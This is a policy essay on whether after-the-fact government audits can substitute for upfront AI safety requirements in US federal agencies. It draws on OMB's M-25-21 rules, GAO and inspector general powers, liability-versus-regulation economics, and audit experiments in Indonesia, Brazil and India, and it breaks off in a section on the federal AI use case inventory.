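# Can After-the-Fact Government Auditing Substitute for Upfront AI Safety Requirements?

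## What are after-the-fact audits and upfront AI safety requirements?

Upfront AI safety requirements oblige a government agency to test an AI system, assess whom it might harm, or get approval before using it. In after-the-fact audits, independent auditors examine a system already in development or use, publish their findings and recommend changes. In the United States, most upfront requirements come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI policy for federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general inside the agencies conduct the audits. Upfront requirements take time and staff and can delay useful systems, which raises the question of whether audits could replace them.

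### Who the auditors are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), led by the Comptroller General, audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to NASA's acting technology chief, describes the office as independent and non-partisan. GAO can evaluate a program on its own initiative, and must evaluate one when either chamber of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks.

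GAO's main power is access to records, which Congress set out in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. When an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to describe the record and give a reason for withholding it. GAO can then report the refusal to the President, OMB, the Attorney General and Congress. Twenty days after that, it can sue, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. GAO cannot sue over activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically shields. The President or the OMB director can also block a suit by certifying that a record falls under certain exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's operations. GAO can subpoena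 a company's records only where a law or an agreement with the company already gives it access. This limit matters when an agency buys its AI from a vendor.

A right to records does not guarantee cooperation. Officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet with GAO auditors who were preparing *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the AI requirements that federal agencies face, though the science office sent written comments instead.

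An inspector general heads an independent office of audit and investigation (an OIG) inside an agency. In July 2026, 70 inspectors general held positions created by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The President appoints half of them, with the Senate's consent, and can remove those appointees. Agency heads appoint the other half. Most work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which Congress wrote to end the conflict of interest that arises when the people who run a program also control its auditors.

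Inspectors general report to the agency head and to Congress. They can read agency records directly, issue subpoenas, question people under oath and hire their own staff. An agency head can forbid an audit only in some national security cases. Most inspectors general must post any recommendation for corrective action online within three days of sending the final version to the agency. Their reach is narrower than GAO's. For example, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examines only that department, while GAO can audit the use of the same AI product across the whole government.

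An OIG conducts audits, inspections, and investigations. The Congressional Research Service gives examples from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the OIG audited waiting times at several medical centers in one region, inspected access to care at a single facility, and investigated employees elsewhere for allegedly manipulating waiting-time figures. Audits and inspections examine programs and end in recommendations, while investigations target a person or contractor and can end in prosecution or dismissal.

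Congress gave neither GAO nor the inspectors general the power to switch off an agency's system or to fine an agency that ignores them. The closest thing to an emergency warning is the seven-day letter. An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the agency head immediately. The agency head must then send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days, but the system can keep running throughout this process.

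### How a performance audit works

A performance audit examines how a program works rather than whether its accounts are in order. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book, sets the rules for these audits. Its latest revision applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. The central requirement, in GAO's *Chapter 8* on fieldwork, is that auditors obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence" to give a reasonable basis for their findings.

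Suppose a housing agency buys a machine-learning model that scores rental assistance applications for signs of fraud. Staff put any application with a high score on hold. Eight months after the model goes live, a congressional committee asks GAO to look into it.

The auditors begin with an objective. In Chapter 7 of an earlier edition of the standards, GAO suggested thinking of objectives as questions about the program that auditors answer by assessing evidence against criteria. Here the question is whether the agency tested the model adequately before using it and has monitored its errors since.

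The auditors next choose their criteria, the law, policy or accepted practice against which they will measure the agency. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training guide for government auditors, defines criteria broadly as what is "required, desired, or achievable". In the housing case, the auditors choose OMB's rules on testing and monitoring.

Then the auditors establish the condition, which is the actual situation. They learn that the vendor tested the model on applications from two cities and that the agency ran no tests. They draw 300 held applications and find that 90 came from eligible households. The cause is what explains the gap between the condition and the criteria. In this case, the contract gave the agency no right to the vendor's test results, and no office in the agency was responsible for tracking errors. The effect is that eligible families waited seven extra weeks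 for help with the rent.

The auditors base their recommendations on the cause. They recommend that the agency head have the model tested on applications from every region, assign the monitoring to a named office, and stop the automatic holds until the test is done. GAO sends the agency a draft. The agency agrees to the test and the monitoring but rejects the pause, which it is free to do. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. It later reported that ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position, and two each disagreed with one recommendation.

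Follow-up can last for years. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it judges that the agency has carried it out, then marks it closed as implemented. In the meantime, GAO can remind officials of the recommendation, as it did in the January 2026 letter to NASA, and Congress can hold hearings. If the housing audit takes ten months, as GAO's 2025 review of AI requirements did, the model will have been running for a year and a half when the report appears.

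The term "after-the-fact" is imprecise, because auditors often examine a program while the agency is still building it. The Yellow Book also allows for prospective analysis, in which auditors examine what may happen under stated assumptions. Even in these cases, auditors review choices the agency has already made, and the agency can proceed with its plans without waiting for their conclusions.

### What agencies can have to do beforehand

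Upfront requirements differ mainly in who has to be satisfied. Testing means running the system on realistic cases before anyone relies on it. An impact assessment is a written account of what the system is for, what data went into it, whom it could harm and what the agency will do about that harm. An agency can do both itself.

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running an IT system, made after reviewing a security assessment. The decision concerns security more than accuracy, so the housing agency's model could have a valid ATO and still put the wrong families on hold. OMB requires agencies to follow the ATO process for AI systems as they do for other systems, and to separately review the risks of each AI use case.

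Licensing is the strictest upfront requirement, because an outside body makes the decision. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Under OMB's rules for federal AI, by contrast, each agency approves its own uses.

### How the federal rules developed

The current rules developed from two presidential orders, two statutes and a memorandum that OMB has since replaced. GAO dates the start of rules for AI in day-to-day federal operations to December 2020, when President Trump issued Executive Order 13960. The order set common principles for how agencies design, acquire and use AI. In the same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which required OMB to issue guidance to agencies. Among other things, the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 put into law the requirement that each agency keep an AI use case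 inventory, a list of its AI applications.

In December 2023, three years after the AI in Government Act, GAO reported that OMB had still not issued the required guidance, so agencies could not draw up plans to comply with it. By then President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110, with more than 100 requirements for agencies. OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024. It sorted the riskier uses of AI into two classes, safety-impacting and rights-impacting, and gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to put safeguards in place.

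President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later ordered a revision of OMB's memoranda. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept much of the substance. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB kept the waiver process and now explicitly requires agencies to disclose waivers, but it dropped some uses from the high-risk list, including AI that affects election infrastructure. M-25-21 also replaced the earlier two classes with a single "high-impact" class. The policy analyst Anex-Reis, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, expected this to be easier for agencies because they have only one determination to make.

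OMB added to the rules in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on the terms that agencies must write into contracts for large language models. It expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. As of July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda included no replacement for M-25-21.

### What M-25-21 requires

Everything turns on whether a use of AI is high-impact. OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

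- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

A system can be high-impact even with a human in the loop. OMB also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, and detecting fraud in government services. The fraud category would cover the housing agency's model. An official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision.

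The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies considerable discretion. Screening job applicants is on the list of presumed categories. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, concluded that AI that helps evaluate applicants likely falls outside the class that needs extra safeguards, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 permits that reading in principle, because a tool can contribute to a sensitive decision without its output being the main basis for it.

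For whatever remains in the class, agencies must carry out seven minimum risk management practices.

| Practice | When it applies | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Before use | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks |
| AI impact assessment | Before use, with later updates | Document purpose, data, likely effects, costs and a schedule for reassessment; obtain an independent review and a signed acceptance of risk |
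| Ongoing monitoring | During use | Look for adverse effects and for changes in the system or its setting |
| Training | During use | Train operators to interpret the output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | During use | Provide for intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe when practicable |
| Remedies or appeals | After a decision | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
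| Public feedback | Design through use | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Only testing and the impact assessment are strictly upfront. The other five practices run wholly or partly through the life of the system, so the federal rules already combine checks before and after a system is put into use. These checks differ from an audit because the agency must perform them on itself, whether or not anyone inspects it.

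The requirements vary in strictness. An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model must still test it, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. The reviewer of an impact assessment must have had no part in developing the system, but works for the same agency and has no veto. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who may well also be answerable for the program's results. Phrases such as "when appropriate" also make compliance harder to audit than an unconditional requirement would.

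Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. The memorandum covers both existing and new AI, so a system already in use could run for that year without the practices. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

There are several exceptions to this requirement. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices, and the memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems. Pilot projects are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and they are of "limited scale and duration", for which OMB set no maximum. The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. A waiver requires a written risk assessment finding that the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer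 must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

That relies heavily on one official, who is also responsible for spreading AI through the agency. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer with that role may grant waivers sparingly, but has little reason to look hard for problems.

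### Who can enforce an OMB memorandum

M-25-21 binds federal agencies as an instruction from within the executive branch. OMB addressed it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, and wrote most of its safeguards with the word "must". The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue such guidance, so the memorandum has a basis in statute. But the seven practices appear in the memorandum and not in the Act, so an administration can rewrite them without a vote in Congress, just as M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 after barely a year.

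The executive branch is responsible for enforcement. OMB can ask an agency for proof of compliance at any time, through periodic reviews or the annual inventory, and each agency must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036. OMB also has informal leverage because it prepares the President's budget. However, the memorandum sets no fines, and the agency running a non-compliant system is the one that must shut it down.

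Members of the public cannot enforce M-25-21. OMB states that the memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. A family whose rental assistance was delayed by the housing model might have a claim under another law, but not under the memorandum. GAO and the inspectors general can examine whether an agency has complied and tell Congress when it has not. Their reports are often the only outside check, which is one reason auditing and upfront rules are hard to separate.

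### Three versions of the question

Whether auditing can substitute for upfront requirements depends on what information the auditors would have, and the housing agency's model shows how much difference that makes.

If audits replaced upfront rules, agencies would have no duty to test or assess AI before using it. Auditors could still judge the agency against privacy law, civil rights law and the housing program's own goals. They could report that eligible families had waited seven weeks too long, but they would have a harder time faulting the agency for not running the test, because no rule required it.

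Under audits with voluntary principles, agencies could choose whether to follow published good practice. GAO's 2021 accountability framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and lists questions for auditors to ask about each. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has also issued a framework for managing AI risk. Auditors could cite these frameworks when criticizing the housing agency, but the agency could answer that it had considered the advice and decided not to follow it.

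Auditors who check binding rules would cite M-25-21, and the agency would then have to comply, obtain a waiver and publish its reasons, or stop using the model. The United States has roughly this arrangement on paper, and auditing in it supports the upfront requirements rather than replacing them. A successful audit under M-25-21 is therefore weak evidence for abolishing the memorandum, since the auditors took their standard from it.

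## When can checks made afterwards replace rules set beforehand?

Economists have long studied the similar question of whether to prevent accidents by making people pay for the harm they cause or by telling them in advance what precautions to take. Auditors collect no damages, so an audit is a weaker threat than a lawsuit. But both come after the event, so they can prevent the first harm only if people expect them and take more care.

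### Liability and safety regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that matter when choosing between regulation and liability (the duty to pay for harm).

The first consideration is who knows more about the risky activity. If the people running it understand it better than a regulator does, it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and hold them responsible for the results. The housing agency that bought the fraud-scoring model knows its applicants and its backlog better than OMB does, which favors checking afterwards. But if the vendor did the testing and did not share the results, neither the agency nor OMB knows much about the model.

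How well liability deters accidents also depends on the injurer's ability to pay. A company with $5 million in assets has no more financial reason to avoid a $50 million accident than a $5 million one, since either would take everything it has. A federal agency will not go bankrupt, but it pays with public money, and the official who decided to skip a test may lose nothing.

Whoever causes a harm may also escape liability, because victims may not notice the harm or know who caused it, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. A family whose rent assistance comes seven weeks late could easily blame ordinary bureaucracy and never learn that a model had flagged its application.

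Finally, the rarer the harm, the more administrative cost favors checking afterwards. A regulator has to deal with everyone who carries on the activity, including the many who would never have hurt anybody, while courts and auditors spend money only on the cases they take up.

Knowledge and administrative cost therefore tend to favor liability, while limited ability to pay and the chance of escaping liability favor regulation. Shavell (1984) concluded in a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. A regulator with imperfect information sets one level of care for everybody, which is too strict for the safest activities and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability adjusts to the size of the harm, but some injurers escape it. When the two are used together, regulation sets a minimum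 level of care for those who would otherwise do too little, and the threat of liability leads those engaged in the most dangerous activities to take more care than the minimum.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone escapes a lawsuit or goes bankrupt. In their model, set out in a 1987 working paper with the same title, x is a firm's level of precaution, C(x) is its cost, and A(x) is the expected cost of accidents, which falls as precaution rises. The best x for society minimizes C(x) + A(x). Under a negligence rule, the firm pays for an accident only if a court finds its precautions inadequate. The firm cannot be sure how much precaution the court will require, so it estimates R(x), the probability that the court will rule against it, and minimizes C(x) + A(x)R(x).

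Uncertainty about the legal standard can lead a firm to take too little precaution or too much. It may take too little because it might not be held liable for an accident, so it expects to pay only part of the cost. It may take too much because more precaution lowers its chance of being held liable, and a small improvement might save it from paying anything. The second effect is stronger when the standard is fairly clear. When the standard is very uncertain, a little extra care hardly changes the odds in court, so the firm takes too little.

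Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of an uncertain standard. It was then a new technology, and nobody could say how much testing was enough. An agency is in much the same position if its auditors have only voluntary AI principles to measure it against. In their model, adding a minimum safety standard makes a firm take more care, which helps if the firm was taking too little and does harm if it was already taking too much. The best minimum is below the ideal level of precaution, because the threat of liability leads the firm to take the remaining precautions.

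The three economists also argued that upfront rules should stand alone when the chance of a successful lawsuit is zero. This can happen when a harm is so new that nobody knows whom it will affect, though people suspect it could be catastrophic, or when many victims each lose too little to notice. Some uses of government AI plausibly fit one of these descriptions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument for combining upfront rules with liability needs one further, mild assumption. A more practical weakness is that the three economists' model assumes perfect enforcement of the upfront rule, which makes regulation look better than it is likely to be.

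### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose an agency can spend $2 million to test an AI system before using it, and the test would cut the chance of the system causing $50 million of harm from 10% to 2%. That lowers the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million, so the test is worth $4 million, twice what it costs.

Now suppose that no rule requires the test, auditors catch 30% of failures, and the agency pays a penalty equal to the harm from each failure they catch. The expected penalty is $1.5 million for an untested system (10% × 30% × $50 million) and $0.3 million for a tested one. Skipping the test therefore adds $1.2 million in expected penalties but saves $2 million. Many officials would run the test anyway because they care about the public, but an agency that considered only its own budget would skip it.

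For the test to pay, the penalty has to satisfy:

0.08 × detection rate × penalty > $2 million

Here 0.08 is the reduction in the chance of harm. At a 30% detection rate, the penalty must exceed about $83 million, well above the harm itself.

| Share of failures caught | Expected cost of skipping the test, if the penalty is $50 million | Penalty needed before testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 million | $25 million |
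| 50% | $2 million | $50 million |
| 30% | $1.2 million | $83 million |
| 10% | $0.4 million | $250 million |
| 4% | $0.16 million | $625 million |

An upfront rule lowers the penalty needed to deter an agency from skipping tests, even if enforcement is no more thorough. Suppose the agency must test, and auditors examine 30% of systems and penalize the agency for any that it did not test, whether or not harm followed. The penalty then needs to exceed only about $6.7 million ($2 million ÷ 30%), less than a tenth of the earlier figure, because auditors can act on a missing test without waiting for one of the rare failures. But an agency could satisfy the rule with a cheap, useless test, so auditors would also have to judge whether the test was any good.

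### When the only penalty is a published report

GAO and the inspectors general cannot fine anyone, so the penalty is embarrassment and any action Congress takes. For audits to replace a testing rule, the agency in the example would have to dislike a critical report as much as losing $83 million.

Some agencies may strongly dislike a critical report, since Congress can follow it with hearings, new legislation or a smaller budget. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he considered Congress poorly designed for the job. But the threat is weakened by timing, because a manager who skips the test saves money and months of work now, while a successor may be the one who has to answer for the report. If the manager expects a 50% chance of having left by then, the deterrent is halved, and the required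 penalty doubles to about $167 million.

Even if an audit report deters no one, it can reduce harm by alerting an agency to a problem it did not know about. Suppose the $50 million of harm builds up evenly over five years, and auditors report after 18 months. The audit prevents $35 million of the harm if the agency fixes the system that day, or $25 million if the fix takes another year. When harm is slow and reversible, a good audit followed by quick repairs could prevent much of the harm that a test beforehand would have prevented.

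Checks made afterwards cannot replace rules set beforehand when the harm comes all at once or cannot be undone. If a system leaks the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, a report 18 months later may protect the next group but not them. Where victims can be only partly compensated, as with death or serious injury, D'Antoni and Tabbach argue in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* that negligence liability alone is inefficient and that the best policy may combine it with upfront regulation. They studied hazards that potential victims can partly avoid. People who depend on a government benefit often cannot avoid the risk, so prevention by the agency matters more.

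### Who notices the harm

All of these figures depend heavily on the detection rate, which depends on how auditors learn of problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On patrol, Congress or its staff examine a sample of what agencies do, looking for violations. With fire alarms, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and then responds to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because other people do most of the watching and Congress spends its time on problems that voters care about.

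Reviews that GAO starts itself are patrols, while reviews that committees request can begin with an alarm. Fire alarms work well when an AI system fails in public, such as when a benefits website rejects everybody in one county. They work badly when the people harmed see only a slow decision or a rejection letter, because no single applicant can tell that the model is wrong more often about applicants like them. Detecting that pattern requires comparing many cases through a patrol or a test.

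### The arguments for and against prior approval

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made a prominent case for after-the-fact remedies in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show that it will cause serious harm. Regulators cannot foresee most uses of a new technology, good or bad. If they write rules around the worst cases they can imagine, they also block benefits that nobody will ever discover. Courts can instead award damages, consumer protection agencies can pursue fraud, and companies can recall products, all in response to harms that have actually happened.

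Suppose a rule requires the $2 million test from the earlier example for 100 systems. Twenty are like the system in that example, and testing each one yields a net gain of $2 million. The other 80 are safer. Testing lowers each one's chance of causing $50 million of harm from 3% to 1%, which is worth only $1 million, so each test loses $1 million. The rule gains $40 million on the risky systems and loses $80 million on the rest, before counting any delay. The public would be better off with no rule, and better off still with a rule that covered only the 20 risky systems, if officials could identify them in advance. OMB's high-impact class is an attempt to identify such systems.

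Thierer's remedies suit private markets better than government. A family cannot take its application for rent assistance to a competing housing agency the way a customer can leave a bad bank. When an agency pays damages, the loss falls on taxpayers rather than on owners, as it would at a company. Thierer accepted precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so he and supporters of upfront rules disagree partly about how many AI systems pose such a harm.

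*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms, set standards for them, and require approval before anyone used the riskiest. Tutt argued that because developers train learning algorithms on data instead of writing out their rules, even the developers may struggle to predict what the algorithms will do or explain it afterwards. That makes it hard for a court to decide who was at fault, or even whether the algorithm caused the harm. Medicines posed a similar problem, because patients and doctors could not easily judge from their own experience whether a drug worked or was slowly poisoning people. Congress responded by requiring trials before sale.

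In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that developers of high-risk AI show that a system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable before putting it to use. Most importantly, this would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under after-the-fact remedies, an injured person must find evidence about a system that someone else controls, whereas licensing would require the developer to produce that evidence before the system could go on the market.

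Licensing addresses the problem of unnoticed harm better than anything Thierer offers, but it does less about the regulator's ignorance. A licensing office can approve a bad system it does not understand, and officials may then trust that system more because it has a license. Vendors also update models and agencies find new uses for them after approval, so even a strict licensing regime would need later checks.

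### Does the threat of an audit change behavior?

Theory cannot settle how strongly people respond to audits. The best evidence comes from studies comparing similar officials who faced different audits, and most of it concerns corruption.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. The average project cost about $8,900. Villages ordinarily faced a 4% chance of a government audit. After the program awarded the money but before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that the national audit agency would certainly audit them and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

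To measure theft, engineers dug ten core samples from each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Because some sand always blows away, his team also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to find out how much loss was normal.

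In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one, a reduction of about eight percentage points. Most of Olken's estimates were close to that, but one analysis of the main road spending gave a drop of only 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after Olken's engineers had finished measuring, and he found no significant difference between the two groups. This is encouraging for after-the-fact audits, because an expected audit can prevent harm before any auditor arrives. Olken estimated the audits' net benefit at about $245 per village.

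Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. For example, half the villages had not kept the daily expense ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the purchasing rules. Auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in few cases, if any. Detection requires proof as well as a visit, so the detection rate in the testing example is lower than the audit rate.

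Officials also shifted some of their misconduct to hiring, which the audits did not cover. In audited villages, more project jobs went to relatives of the people running the project. Similarly, if an AI audit checked only a model's average accuracy, the agency could improve the average and neglect the applicants for whom the model worked worst.

Olken also tested something close to a fire alarm. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. Missing wages did fall, probably because workers had a personal reason to check their own pay, while no individual had much reason to check the gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. When neighborhood heads did so, they apparently favored villagers who were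 likely to praise the project.

### Which penalties made the difference?

Brazil offers a larger test with more serious consequences. In 2003 its federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. By February 2015, the program had audited 1,949 municipalities, some several times. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017; journal version 2018) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with those audited before. Because the lottery determined which municipalities had already been audited, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

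In Brazil, corruption was about 8% lower in places that had been audited before. A past audit also made a police crackdown or a conviction about 20% more likely. The auditors sent their reports to prosecutors, courts and the federal police, who used them to choose targets and build cases. The number of mayors convicted of misconduct and barred from office rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009.

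Avis and colleagues estimated that 72% of the reduction came from fear of legal consequences. They found much weaker support for audits working by helping voters remove corrupt mayors or by making mayors worry about reelection. The 72% depends on their model of how mayors and voters behave, so it is less certain than the 8%. But other findings support this explanation. In places with local media to report the audits, mayors also cut corruption by 7.5% for each neighboring municipality that was audited. One blogger wrote that a mayor fled in a small plane when the radio announced the arrest of the mayor of a nearby town in Maranhão.

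A short experiment in the same program showed that a credible warning of an audit can be enough to reduce waste and corruption. According to Avis and colleagues, the comptroller told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would pick 30 of them at random to audit a year later. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Auditors in Brazil separated corruption from mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored medical supplies, and past audits did not reduce mismanagement. Fear of prison can make a mayor stop stealing immediately, but it doesn't provide the skill and staff needed to run a clinic well. This matters for AI because when an agency deploys a poorly tested model, the problem is usually closer to mismanagement than to corruption.

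Elections can also work as a penalty, though perhaps not for long. Puerto Rico's comptroller audits municipalities in an order that dates from the 1950s, so chance largely determines whether a report comes out before or after an election. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose report came out before the election. By the next round of audits, the difference had disappeared. They argue that mayors behaved well when a report was about to reach voters, won reelection because of it, and then took advantage of their good reputations. Elections seem to have mattered in Indonesia too, where Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years.

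In Puerto Rico, audits of neighboring municipalities had the opposite effect from the one in Brazil. In *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023) report that auditors' findings of corruption by the mayor or vice-mayor were 34% more common in municipalities where two-thirds of the neighbors had an audit report before an election. They suggest that mayors judge themselves partly by their peers, and that where most officials are corrupt, a cleanup elsewhere can weaken the social pressure to behave. Whatever the cause, a program that audits only a few places may not deter misconduct in the rest.

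### What happens when auditors and regulators have weak incentives?

The pollution experiments in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, are closer to safety regulation. Heavily polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Before the experiments, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of measuring the pollution, which suggests that some auditors did not measure it.

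Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the incentives for a random half of 473 plants. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent engineers repeated a random 20% of their readings to check them. In the second year, the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

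Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The reforms made such false readings 80% less likely. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It had fined or closed plants often enough for owners to take accurate reports seriously. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed.

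A second experiment with the same regulator found much smaller effects. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists had inspectors visit randomly chosen plants more often. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits, but they did not significantly reduce their average pollution. The regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters or impose costly penalties on them. Inspectors were already using their own judgment to find the worst plants, and the extra random visits mostly turned up minor violations that brought no serious punishment.

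The two Gujarat results are consistent. Better information reduced pollution when it exposed plants that the regulator was prepared to punish, but many more visits and citations achieved little without costly penalties. For government AI, this suggests that doubling the number of audits might produce many more findings while barely improving safety.

### Would these results carry over to AI?

People who steal road money know they are doing it, so they can respond to the threat of an audit by stopping. An agency, however, may sincerely believe that a faulty model works. The threat of an audit could prompt it to check, but the Brazilian result on mismanagement suggests that such threats have little effect when the problem is a lack of competence.

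The studies also had unusually good ways to measure harm. An engineer can dig up a road to inspect it, and the law sets a numerical limit on a plant's pollution. To check whether a fraud model held up the wrong families, someone has to investigate a sample of the held applications and determine which families were eligible. Someone also has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

The penalties also differed. Mayors in Brazil risked prosecution, village heads in Indonesia risked public shame and defeat at the next election, and factory owners in Gujarat risked having their plants closed. A career official in a US agency whose AI system fails usually faces none of these. Audits could still work in the United States through professional pride, pressure from Congress or fear of bad press, but these experiments did not test the effect of those pressures in anything like a federal agency.

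Auditors of government AI have some advantages over the auditors in these studies. An AI system can keep a record of every decision it makes, while Olken's engineers had to infer what had happened by digging holes in the roads. Federal agencies may also be more willing to correct an honest mistake than a corrupt mayor is to give up stolen money. If so, just telling them about a problem would achieve more than it did in Brazil or Gujarat.

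The most important limitation of these experiments is that none of them removed the upfront rules. Indonesian villages had purchasing procedures and needed a public meeting's approval before receiving each new installment of their grant. Brazilian mayors were subject to criminal and procurement law, and the plants in Gujarat had legal pollution limits. In each case the researchers varied how well existing rules were enforced, so the results are evidence that audits can make rules work better, but they don't show what audits would achieve without rules.

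## Do auditors know which AI systems the government uses?

Auditors who go on patrol need a list of systems to choose from. In the earlier testing example, auditors examined 30% of AI systems, and a penalty of about $6.7 million was enough to make an agency test. If the list leaves out a third of the systems and auditors examine 30% of the rest, the average system's chance of an audit falls to 20%, and the penalty has to rise to $10 million. The missing systems have close to no chance of an audit, so no realistic penalty would be large enough for them. An agency could therefore avoid both the test and the audit by not reporting a system. A complaint might still lead auditors to an unlisted system, but people rarely complain about AI they don't know exists.

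The federal government's list is the AI use case inventory. Most civilian agencies compile one every year, and OMB combines them.

### How the annual inventory works

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their inventories and until January 28, 2026 to post a public version on their websites. OMB moved the date back because of the 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

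The information comes from the staff who run each system. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a central AI team asks every office to report its AI systems or update its existing entries, and the people responsible for each tool fill in a form. OMB reviews what agencies send but has no independent list to check it against.

Agencies must include AI that they are developing, buying, piloting or have fully deployed, and AI that they have retired since the last inventory. For each use case, they describe the purpose, expected benefits, outputs and data, name any vendor, and state whether the system has an authorization to operate (ATO) and whether it involves personal information. If the AI is high-impact and fully deployed, they must also answer nine questions about safeguards, such as whether they tested it and whether people can appeal its results. OMB tells agencies to include a use case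 when they are unsure whether it belongs in the inventory.

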